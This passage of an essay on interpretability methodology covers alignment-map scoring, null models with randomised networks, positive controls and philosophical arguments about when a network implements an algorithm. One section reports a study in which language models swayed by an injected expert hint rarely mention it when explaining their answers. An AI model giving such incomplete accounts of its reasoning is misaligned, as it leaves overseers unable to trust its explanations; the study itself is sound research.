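Low control scores are harder to interpret, as they were for probes. A map can attach a variable to an arbitrary output only if some change to the activation produces that output. If the control outputs are hard to produce, the map will score low on the control but may still fit a false algorithm whose outputs are easier to produce. The control therefore needs outputs that are about as easy to produce as the real ones, like the other changes to the tens digit.

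A map's description length could be measured by training it on growing sets of swaps and counting the bits needed to send the outputs that the algorithm predicts for the next set. This would penalise a RevNet that can memorise a small set of swaps but can't fit a large one. The scores that Sutter and colleagues reported for maps of increasing complexity are similar to a plot of accuracy against complexity.

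Both approaches penalise maps that are complicated or need a lot of data, but an almost rigid linear map can produce a parasite feature from a few hundred examples. Control tasks are better suited to catching such matches because they test whether an equally simple map can perform a task that we have no reason to expect the network to perform.

### The dead salmon and the random network

A second kind of control keeps the task and replaces the network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 study in which neuroscientists scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis of the scans found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it tested a very large number of locations without correcting for how many would pass by chance.

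The paper reproduces this with a version of BERT whose weights were all random. The researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it and averaged the activations over each sentence. They tested whether the main directions of variation in each layer correlated with whether the review was positive. Several correlations were significant at the 5 per cent level, and a simple probe predicted the sentiment better than chance.

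In an easy case, someone tests 200 unrelated directions at the 5 per cent level and about 10 pass by chance. A standard correction for multiple tests removes this problem. The paper focuses more on results that remain strong after that correction but would be just as strong in a random network.

To detect them, it proposes running the same analysis on B randomised copies of the network and computing

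p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as well as the real network) / (B + 1).

If 3 of 100 copies match or beat the real network, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. With 20 copies, the smallest possible p is 1/21, just below 0.05, so the test takes little compute if each analysis does.

### What happened to the probes

The researchers applied the test to three earlier kinds of probing result, each time with 100 randomised copies. For sentiment in film reviews, probes on every layer of the trained BERT clearly beat guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from probes on random networks, although the trained model's advantage grew in later layers.

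For parts of speech, only BERT's middle layers beat the random networks, and the effects were much smaller than against a baseline that ignores the activations. The comparison with random networks measures what the trained layers add, so the other layers may still contain part-of-speech information. Much of it is already present in the input word vectors and survives a pass through random layers.

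The third test examined the claim that language models represent where places are in the world. It used a Pythia model with 160 million parameters, and the randomised copies kept the trained input vectors. A linear probe on those vectors alone explained about 45 per cent of the variation in latitude and longitude. Random layers lowered this to about 38 per cent by the end of the model, while the trained layers raised it slightly. By the last layers, the difference was about 25 times the typical variation among the randomised copies. The model had therefore learned something about geography beyond its input vectors, but a comparison with guessing would have attributed the probe's entire score to the later layers, including the part the input vectors already explained.

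### Choosing the null model

Besides a null model with entirely random weights, the paper suggests re-initialising a single block of layers, rotating a layer's activations at random, shuffling the labels and using checkpoints from partway through training. Each control tests a different claim. For example, re-initialising one block shows whether a result depends on what that block learned, and using an earlier checkpoint shows whether the result depends on later training.

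The null must also suit the method. A linear probe can undo any rotation, so rotating the activations would leave its accuracy unchanged whether or not its result was genuine. But rotation is a useful null for a claim about individual neurons, because it mixes them.

Random networks have already exposed misleading scores for RevNets on untrained Pythia models and for the labels of sparse autoencoders on random transformers.

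If a trained network scores higher than its random copies, training has produced something that raises the score, but this may not be the proposed mechanism. A parasite feature could pass the test. Training may have created the two directions it links, while a random network would probably have no direction that reliably switches "is" to "are". To rule out a parasite feature, the control network would have to keep both directions and remove only the connection between them, and nobody knows how to build such a network for an arbitrary claim.

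*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* acknowledges this limit. It attributes some false findings to sampling error, which ordinary statistics can handle, and others to measuring something other than what the researcher claims, which null models often reveal. Neither remedy helps when several incompatible explanations fit the same network equally well.

Its reporting proposal therefore covers more than null models. Researchers should say which behaviour they are explaining, which interventions they will test, what kinds of explanation they allow and how they measure error. They should then report how much error remains in the best explanation, which null models that explanation beat, how uncertain the result is and which alternatives are still open. Researchers could still choose a test that favours a particular explanation, but readers would be able to see that choice.

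Reporting uncertainty matters for IIA, which researchers typically give as a single number. If a network gives the predicted output on 90 of 100 sampled swaps, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from roughly 84 to 96 per cent. This interval covers only the uncertainty from sampling swaps. A new training run may also produce a different map, so researchers would have to repeat the search to measure the full uncertainty.

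### Networks with known mechanisms

Null models test whether a method reports a mechanism that is absent. Researchers also need positive controls, which are networks with a known mechanism that the method should find. Tracr, a compiler that Lindner and colleagues released in 2023, turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, so a researcher knows every step the transformer takes. The developers of InterpBench, a 2024 collection of small transformers, instead trained each network until its internal components responded to interchange interventions as a known algorithm predicts. This was meant to produce more realistic weights than a compiler does.

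Sutter and colleagues used the second approach when they trained networks to run either the And-Or-And or the And-Or algorithm. Their results help calibrate IIA scores, because they show that a wrong explanation can reach 75 per cent on a task like this, even with linear maps. On other positive controls, sparse autoencoders missed most of the artificial features when some were rare. Parameter decomposition came close to the right answer on tiny networks.

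Built-in mechanisms are probably easier to find than learned ones. A compiler gives each variable its own place and adds no spare pathways, and a network trained to store a variable in a chosen layer has been pushed towards the arrangement the search assumes. Ordinary language models pack many features into the same directions and often have backup components, so a method that finds a built-in mechanism may still fail on them. Failure on a built-in mechanism is more informative, because a method that misses a mechanism under easy conditions is unlikely to find one in a large model.

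The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, from 2025, also tests methods on ordinary language models. One part tests whether methods can find circuits, and the other tests whether they can find where a model stores a proposed variable, such as the carry in addition. In the second part, DAS did best and SAE features were no better than plain neurons. But nobody independently knows where, or whether, these models store the carry, so the benchmark has to judge a location by whether interventions there have the predicted effect. A parasitic match can do well by that standard. The benchmark is therefore better for comparing how precisely methods control a model than for finding out which of them describe it correctly.

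### A control for one particular variable

In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) proposes pairing every favourable result with a control that removes the identity of the variable in question and keeps as much else as possible the same. His test case is whether a model, when explaining its answer, uses what actually caused that answer.

He gave language models multiple-choice questions along with a sentence saying that an expert had chosen a particular option, which was always wrong. In three models, this raised how often they chose that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. When he asked the models why they had chosen it, their explanations mentioned the expert at most 6.4 per cent of the time. The models may have ignored the expert's opinion when writing the explanation, or used it without mentioning it.

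To choose between these, Eftekharizadeh ran three tests of whether the expert's choice influenced the explanation. He measured influence by the change in the model's probabilities for the explanation's next word. The first two tests used data from the development stage.

| Evidence | Favourable result | Control | Result of the control |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few components carry most of the effect | Top components had 2.42 times the effect of random ones | Repeat on separate questions, with a required ratio of 2 | Ratio of 1.85 |
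| Activations copied from the answering stage change the explanation | Change of 0.194 | Copy from a run in which the expert chose another option | Change of 0.189 |
| Erasing a direction that encodes the expert's choice changes the explanation | Largest effect in any model, in Llama-3.2-3B | Erase a direction fitted to scrambled labels | 61 to 76 per cent of the effect |

In the third test, he fitted directions that predicted which option the expert had named, and they explained about 95 per cent of the relevant variation in Llama-3.2-3B. He then built two controls. One was a random direction drawn to match the overall spread of the activations (their covariance). The other came from the same fitting procedure after he had scrambled the option labels. He compared the effect of the real direction, θ, with that of a control, θ₀, using

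R = |θ₀| / |θ|.

The claim passed only if the upper end of the 95 per cent confidence interval for R was below 0.5. The real effect also had to differ from zero, and the control's effect had to be close to zero compared with the effect of changing the expert's choice. Eftekharizadeh set these rules before looking at the test data.

The real direction beat the covariance-matched one in all three repetitions, so a study with only that control could have reported a success. But directions from scrambled labels had most of the same effect, so the claim failed. The effect was also only 0.28 per cent of what changing the expert's choice would have done.

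The scrambled control may be too strict. It fits directions to the same differences between activations, which came from changing the expert's choice, so the directions may still carry information about that choice even though they no longer match particular options. If so, the result counts against the claim that this direction has an effect specific to one pair of options, but the explanation might still depend on the expert's choice more generally. Eftekharizadeh calls the comparison a stress test and notes that scrambling also changes which options are paired.

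A fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, passed all the rules when he replaced the part of the activation along the direction with its value from a run with a different expert choice. He then found that replacements along the real direction had changed the activation about three times as much as those along the scrambled direction and twelve times as much as those along the covariance-matched one, although all three directions had the same length. The larger change may explain the larger effect. He reported this problem along with the pass and did not alter the rules afterwards.

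The proposal makes a causal claim easy to refute by naming the control in advance and specifying how large its effect must be for the claim to fail. But the test represents the expert's choice by directions in one layer, so it could miss a non-linear code or one stored elsewhere. Eftekharizadeh therefore treats a failed claim as "not established" for the route he tested, and leaves open whether the model uses the expert's choice in some other way.

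## Predicting new cases as a limit on the map

Even if a map passes every control, its score may still depend on the particular swaps that researchers used to fit it. One proposal is to accept a map only if it also predicts the results of other interventions. This proposal grew out of a long philosophical debate about when a physical system carries out a computation.

### Putnam, Searle and Chalmers on implementation

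In the 1960s, philosophers such as Hilary Putnam suggested that a system carries out a computation if some mapping pairs its physical states with the computation's states, so that each physical change corresponds to a step. According to Geiger, Harding and Icard, later "triviality" arguments convinced many people that this condition is too easy to meet. The best known come from Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992).

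Suppose a stone warms in the sun from 10 degrees to 11, 12 and then 13, and a machine runs through the states A, B, A, B. If we pair 10 and 12 degrees with A, and 11 and 13 degrees with B, every change in the stone corresponds to a step of the machine. A different pairing would match the stone to a machine that runs A, A, B, B. Because the stone never repeats a temperature, we can match it to any sequence of four states by choosing the right pairing.

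These pairings describe only what the stone did, not what it would have done if it had started in another state or received a different input. David Chalmers (1996) replied to the triviality arguments by requiring more structure. He treated a computation's state as a list of components, like the cells of a computer's memory. On his account, each component needs its own part of the physical system, so a stone with a single temperature doesn't qualify. The parts must also affect one another as the computation's rules prescribe. If the second component copies the first, for example, changing the part that stands for the first must change the part that stands for the second.

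Causal abstraction takes a similar approach to this reply. It treats separate coordinates as the parts and uses interchange interventions to test what would happen if those coordinates had other values.

### How the theorem reopens the problem

The unrestricted maps that Sutter and colleagues construct satisfy Chalmers's requirements, even though those requirements seem to rule out contrived mappings. Each variable has its own coordinate, and the claims about what would happen after a swap are true.

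Requiring separate parts limits the mapping only if something other than the mapping determines what the parts are. An alignment map defines its own parts, and an unrestricted one can define them to fit whichever algorithm the researcher has in mind. Geiger, Harding and Icard regard the theorem as an even stronger triviality argument than the earlier ones, because it applies to a definition that already requires causal structure. But the theorem covers only algorithms that solve the same task as the network, whereas the stone could match any machine.

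Philosophers have suggested two kinds of further restriction. One allows only "natural" parts, and the other relies on an independent theory of what a system's internal states represent. Geiger, Harding and Icard object that neither follows from their account of causal explanation, which requires only the ability to control a system and to answer questions about what would happen if it were different.

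### From implementation to explanation

They accept the theorem's conclusion but deny that it matters much. A contrived map meets every requirement of their account of causal explanation. For each variable in the algorithm, it specifies a change to the network that has the predicted effect, and a researcher can change one variable without disturbing the others. They suggest reading the proof as a recipe for controlling a network. So they are inclined to say that the network implements the algorithm, but add that a true claim of this kind may explain very little.

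They base their argument on what people want from explanations. Usually we have seen a small sample of what a system does and want to know about the rest, or how further training will change it. We rarely want to explain one fixed list of behaviours in one system at one moment, and many tasks, such as summarising a text, don't have a complete list of cases. A good explanation must therefore help us predict what the system will do in new circumstances.

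Geiger, Harding and Icard give the example of a child who solves the hierarchical equality task with a pair of shapes and a pair of faces. One hypothesis is that she works out whether the shapes match (B₁) and whether the faces match (B₂), then compares the results. If she can tell an upward arrow from a downward one, this hypothesis predicts that she will succeed when arrows replace the faces, because B₂ can record whether the arrows match. If she fails, B₂ represented sameness only for a limited range of objects.

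The prediction depends on the child treating arrows as she treats faces. Similarly, a network has to apply the variable that the map found to new inputs. Geiger, Harding and Icard expect this to happen if the variable is "native" to how the network works, but see little hope of it otherwise. They think this could partly justify a focus on linear maps, but they expect the right restriction on maps to differ between brains and artificial networks, and between tasks.

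They cite Huang and colleagues (2025) as evidence that a good map can help with prediction. That study used linear maps to locate variables in language models. The locations helped to predict how well the models would do on altered versions of a task, such as deciding whether a price lies between two numbers when the price is in Canadian dollars or Turkish lira. Roughly, the models succeeded when they processed the new question with an algorithm they already used. This result supports the link between mechanism and prediction, although predicting whether a model will answer correctly is different from predicting what it will do after a new swap.

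### A contrived map that generalises

One of Geiger, Harding and Icard's own examples shows a limit of their answer. In the circuit where D₁ records whether the first pair matches and D₂ holds the final answer, a non-linear map recovers B₂ by checking whether D₁ and D₂ are equal. They acknowledge a strong intuition that this circuit doesn't really implement the algorithm with two equalities, and suggest that the intuition is about what makes a good explanation.

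Suppose we replace the second pair with arrows and the circuit still answers correctly. If the first pair matches and the arrows don't, then D₁ = 1 and D₂ = 0, so the map gives B₂ = 0. Setting B₁ to 0 and translating back gives D₁ = 0 and D₂ = 1. The circuit now answers "same", as the algorithm predicts for two mismatched pairs. The other swaps work too, so the map generalises perfectly.

The map fails only if D₂ is wrong, because D₁ depends only on the first pair, which hasn't changed. But D₂ is the circuit's answer, which we can check without a map, so in this example requiring the map to predict new cases adds nothing to a test of behaviour. The algorithm does make a risky prediction, that the circuit will handle arrows correctly, and a failure would count against the algorithm. If the circuit succeeds, though, we still don't know whether it computes the second equality as a separate step.

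### Which new cases test the network

Sutter and colleagues already scored their maps on swaps not used for training, so their experiments can show what we learn from different kinds of new case. The table compares several of their results.

| What was new in the test | Network | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Objects from the same range | Untrained equality network | Over 80% IIA with the most complex map |
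| Objects from the same range | Network trained to use And-Or | Perfect IIA for the wrong algorithm, with a RevNet |
| Sentences with familiar names | Untrained Pythia models | Perfect IIA with a RevNet |
| Sentences with new names | Untrained Pythia-410M | No match found |
| Sentences with new names | Trained Pythia-410M | Perfect IIA with a RevNet and reasonably high IIA with a linear map |

In the main experiments on indirect object identification, the training and test data shared no sentences but could share names. In an appendix, Sutter and colleagues repeated the experiment with no shared names. In the discussion section, they describe the result as a general failure of the learned map on new names, but the appendix reports that failure only for the untrained model. The maps for the trained model generalized well to the new names.

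New sentences therefore exposed the false match only when they also contained new names. But new values aren't always enough. In the equality task, almost none of the test objects had appeared in training, yet the RevNet still did well on a random network, probably because more than a million training swaps let it interpolate between the objects it had seen.

Names are harder to interpolate between. An untrained language model gives each token its own random vector, so a map trained to handle "Juana" has learned very little about "Kristi". A trained model probably represents names in similar ways, and its later layers can copy a name from the text, so the map only has to change the information about which name comes next. If this is right, a new case is a good test when the map can handle it only by relying on a similarity that the network has learned.

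This interpretation rests on one task and one size of model. The failure could also come partly from the search for a map, since maps for untrained models can be slow to train. A map trained on many more names might learn a general way to tell whether two random vectors are the same, and so work on new names in an untrained network.

The success in the trained model is also less informative than it looks, because Sutter and colleagues did not test a rival algorithm on the new names. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a wrong explanation of a trained network would fail. Parasite features would be hard to catch by testing the map on new words. They can already pass tests on new sentences, and a trained model probably represents gender in much the same way for nouns that weren't used to train the map.

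Testing the map on new kinds of intervention might be stricter. When Sutter and colleagues studied the algorithm with both equalities, a third of the swaps replaced B₁, a third B₂, and a third both. They generated the training and test swaps the same way. A researcher could instead train the map only on swaps of one variable and test it on swaps of both.

If the coordinates for B₁ and B₂ record only whether each pair matches, this test involves nothing new, because the single swaps have already produced all four combinations of match and mismatch. But if the coordinates also carry other information, such as the serial numbers in the theorem's proof, replacing both variables from two different sources creates mixtures that are new to the map. The test could detect a map that stores extra information in a variable's coordinates. It would be less useful for detecting a parasite feature, whose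 coordinate may contain only the wrong variable.

### What a finite set of inputs can establish

A more basic objection is that passing any test of this kind implies nothing about new inputs unless we assume something more. Suppose a network matches an algorithm on a thousand inputs, under every swap between them. A second network could treat those inputs in exactly the same way and follow a different rule for all others. Both networks pass the test, but only one will match the algorithm on the next input.

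One reply is that random sampling can supply the assumption. If a map gets all of 10,000 randomly chosen swaps right, we can be 95 per cent confident that its error rate on swaps from the same source is below about 0.03 per cent. This calculation assumes nothing about encoding or simplicity. But it also doesn't distinguish a trained network from a random one, so the maps for untrained Pythia models would pass this test on familiar names.

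In a stronger version of the objection, the explanation is already wrong about the inputs that researchers tested. Imagine a network that receives a person's country of birth and country of residence, but uses only the country of residence to name the currency they use. In the test data, everyone lives in the country where they were born. A researcher proposes an algorithm that stores the country of birth in a variable and uses it to look up the currency. The researcher then matches this variable to the place where the network stores the country of residence.

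Every swap changes the network's answer as the algorithm predicts. For example, replacing "France" with "Japan" changes the answer from euros to yen. But a single case of someone who has moved from France to Japan refutes the explanation, because the algorithm predicts euros and the network answers yen.

The researcher could save the explanation by restricting it to people who live where they were born. Such restrictions are reasonable, since networks often use methods that work on typical inputs and fail on unusual ones. Here, the restriction makes all the predictions correct, but the explanation is still wrong about the cause, because the network never used the country of birth, even for people who had not moved. The new case revealed an error that was there from the start, so correct predictions are evidence that an explanation is faithful, but they don't make it faithful.

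Unlike most other scientists, researchers studying a network can run it on any input they like, so they don't have to wait for a case of someone who has moved. But they first have to suspect that birth and residence might matter separately, and a large model has far too many such distinctions to test them all.

### Requiring success on shifted distributions

Researchers can reduce their dependence on one sample by requiring a map to work on several distributions of inputs. Distributionally robust optimisation, a standard technique in statistics and machine learning, does this by minimising the worst error over a chosen set. For an alignment map φ, the aim would be to find

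min over φ of [ max over P in 𝒫 of error(φ, P) ],

where 𝒫 is the set of distributions and error(φ, P) is the share of swaps drawn from P that give the wrong output.

Suppose 95 per cent of the sentences in a sample contain common names and the rest contain rare ones. A map that always works for common names and never for rare ones has an IIA of 95 per cent on this sample. If 𝒫 also includes a distribution in which half the sentences contain rare names, the map's worst error over 𝒫 is 50 per cent. A map with an IIA of 90 per cent for both kinds of name scores lower on the original sample, but its worst error is 10 per cent. The robust method therefore selects the second map.

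The researcher has to choose 𝒫, the set of distributions used to fit the map. A common choice is every distribution within a certain distance of the sample, but the result then depends on how the researcher measures distance. Two names may be close because both are first names, or far apart because they share no letters. Choosing a distance measure therefore again assumes something about which inputs the network treats alike. Fitting the map to more distributions also leaves fewer to test it on, so a researcher who wants to test its predictions on new cases must keep at least one shifted distribution out of the fitting.

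Robustness can't exclude every contrived map either, because under the theorem's assumptions an unrestricted map has zero error for any distribution over the network's inputs. Widening the set of inputs would rule out the algorithm that uses the country of birth, which gives wrong answers for people who have moved, but it can't distinguish between two algorithms that always give the same answers on ordinary runs.

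### What "generalises" assumes

If a perfect map always exists, the criterion has to be that researchers can use a limited set of examples to find a map that works on new cases, not just that such a map exists. The network with two hidden neurons that solves XOR illustrates what this requirement adds.

Suppose a researcher fits an unrestricted map to 11 of the 12 mixtures of coordinates that no ordinary run produces, and holds out the mixture (4, 3) for testing. The map can send (4, 3) to an activation that makes the network answer 1 or to one that makes it answer 0, and both choices are compatible with the other 11 mixtures. Unrestricted maps therefore give no prediction for (4, 3) unless the fitting method is biased toward one of the choices.

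Every practical method of fitting a map is biased toward some ways of extending it to new cases. A rotation and a RevNet trained by gradient descent, for example, generalise differently. Requiring a map to generalise therefore means assuming something about which maps are simple or easy to learn. If the method can fit only rotations, that assumption is again the linear representation hypothesis.

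Maps for wrong algorithms aren't always too complicated to learn, though it would help if they were. Geiger, Harding and Icard seem to suggest otherwise when they write that even multi-layered reversible networks (RevNets) couldn't learn the necessary interventions in Sutter and colleagues' experiments. The RevNets did learn them for the algorithms with one or both equalities. They failed for the algorithm that stores the first object, where a larger RevNet might have succeeded.

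Still, the new assumption has two advantages over requiring linear maps. It doesn't rule out non-linear codes in advance, so a researcher who found an onion representation could accept it if the map predicted what happened with new symbols or longer sequences. Researchers can also test different families of maps on the same new cases and count the results for or against each family. But two very different maps may both succeed, as the RevNet and the linear map largely did on new names in the trained Pythia model.

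A preference for simple algorithms is a further assumption. Geiger, Harding and Icard imagine a network that nearly always computes whether two inputs match but treats one mismatched pair as a match. An algorithm must include this exception to fit the network perfectly. A simpler algorithm without it may still explain more, because it lets us say that the network misrepresents that pair. They also suggest that simple algorithms may predict better in general, though the algorithm with the exception predicts better on this pair.

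One argument for preferring simple algorithms rests on evidence that people and neural networks both tend to learn compact rules. In some networks, general methods gradually replace memorised answers during training, and the ability to handle new cases seems to appear at the same time. Some philosophers go further and allow claims about what a system represents only if the representation is central to how the system generalises.

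These findings and proposals concern systems that generalise, but some networks don't. If a network has memorised its answers, the faithful explanation is a lookup table. A rule that accepted only explanations that extend successfully to new objects would exclude this one, even though it is true. An explanation should predict the network's actual behaviour, including its failures. The lookup-table explanation predicts that the network will do no better than chance on objects it has never seen, and a researcher can check this by running the network, without fitting a map.
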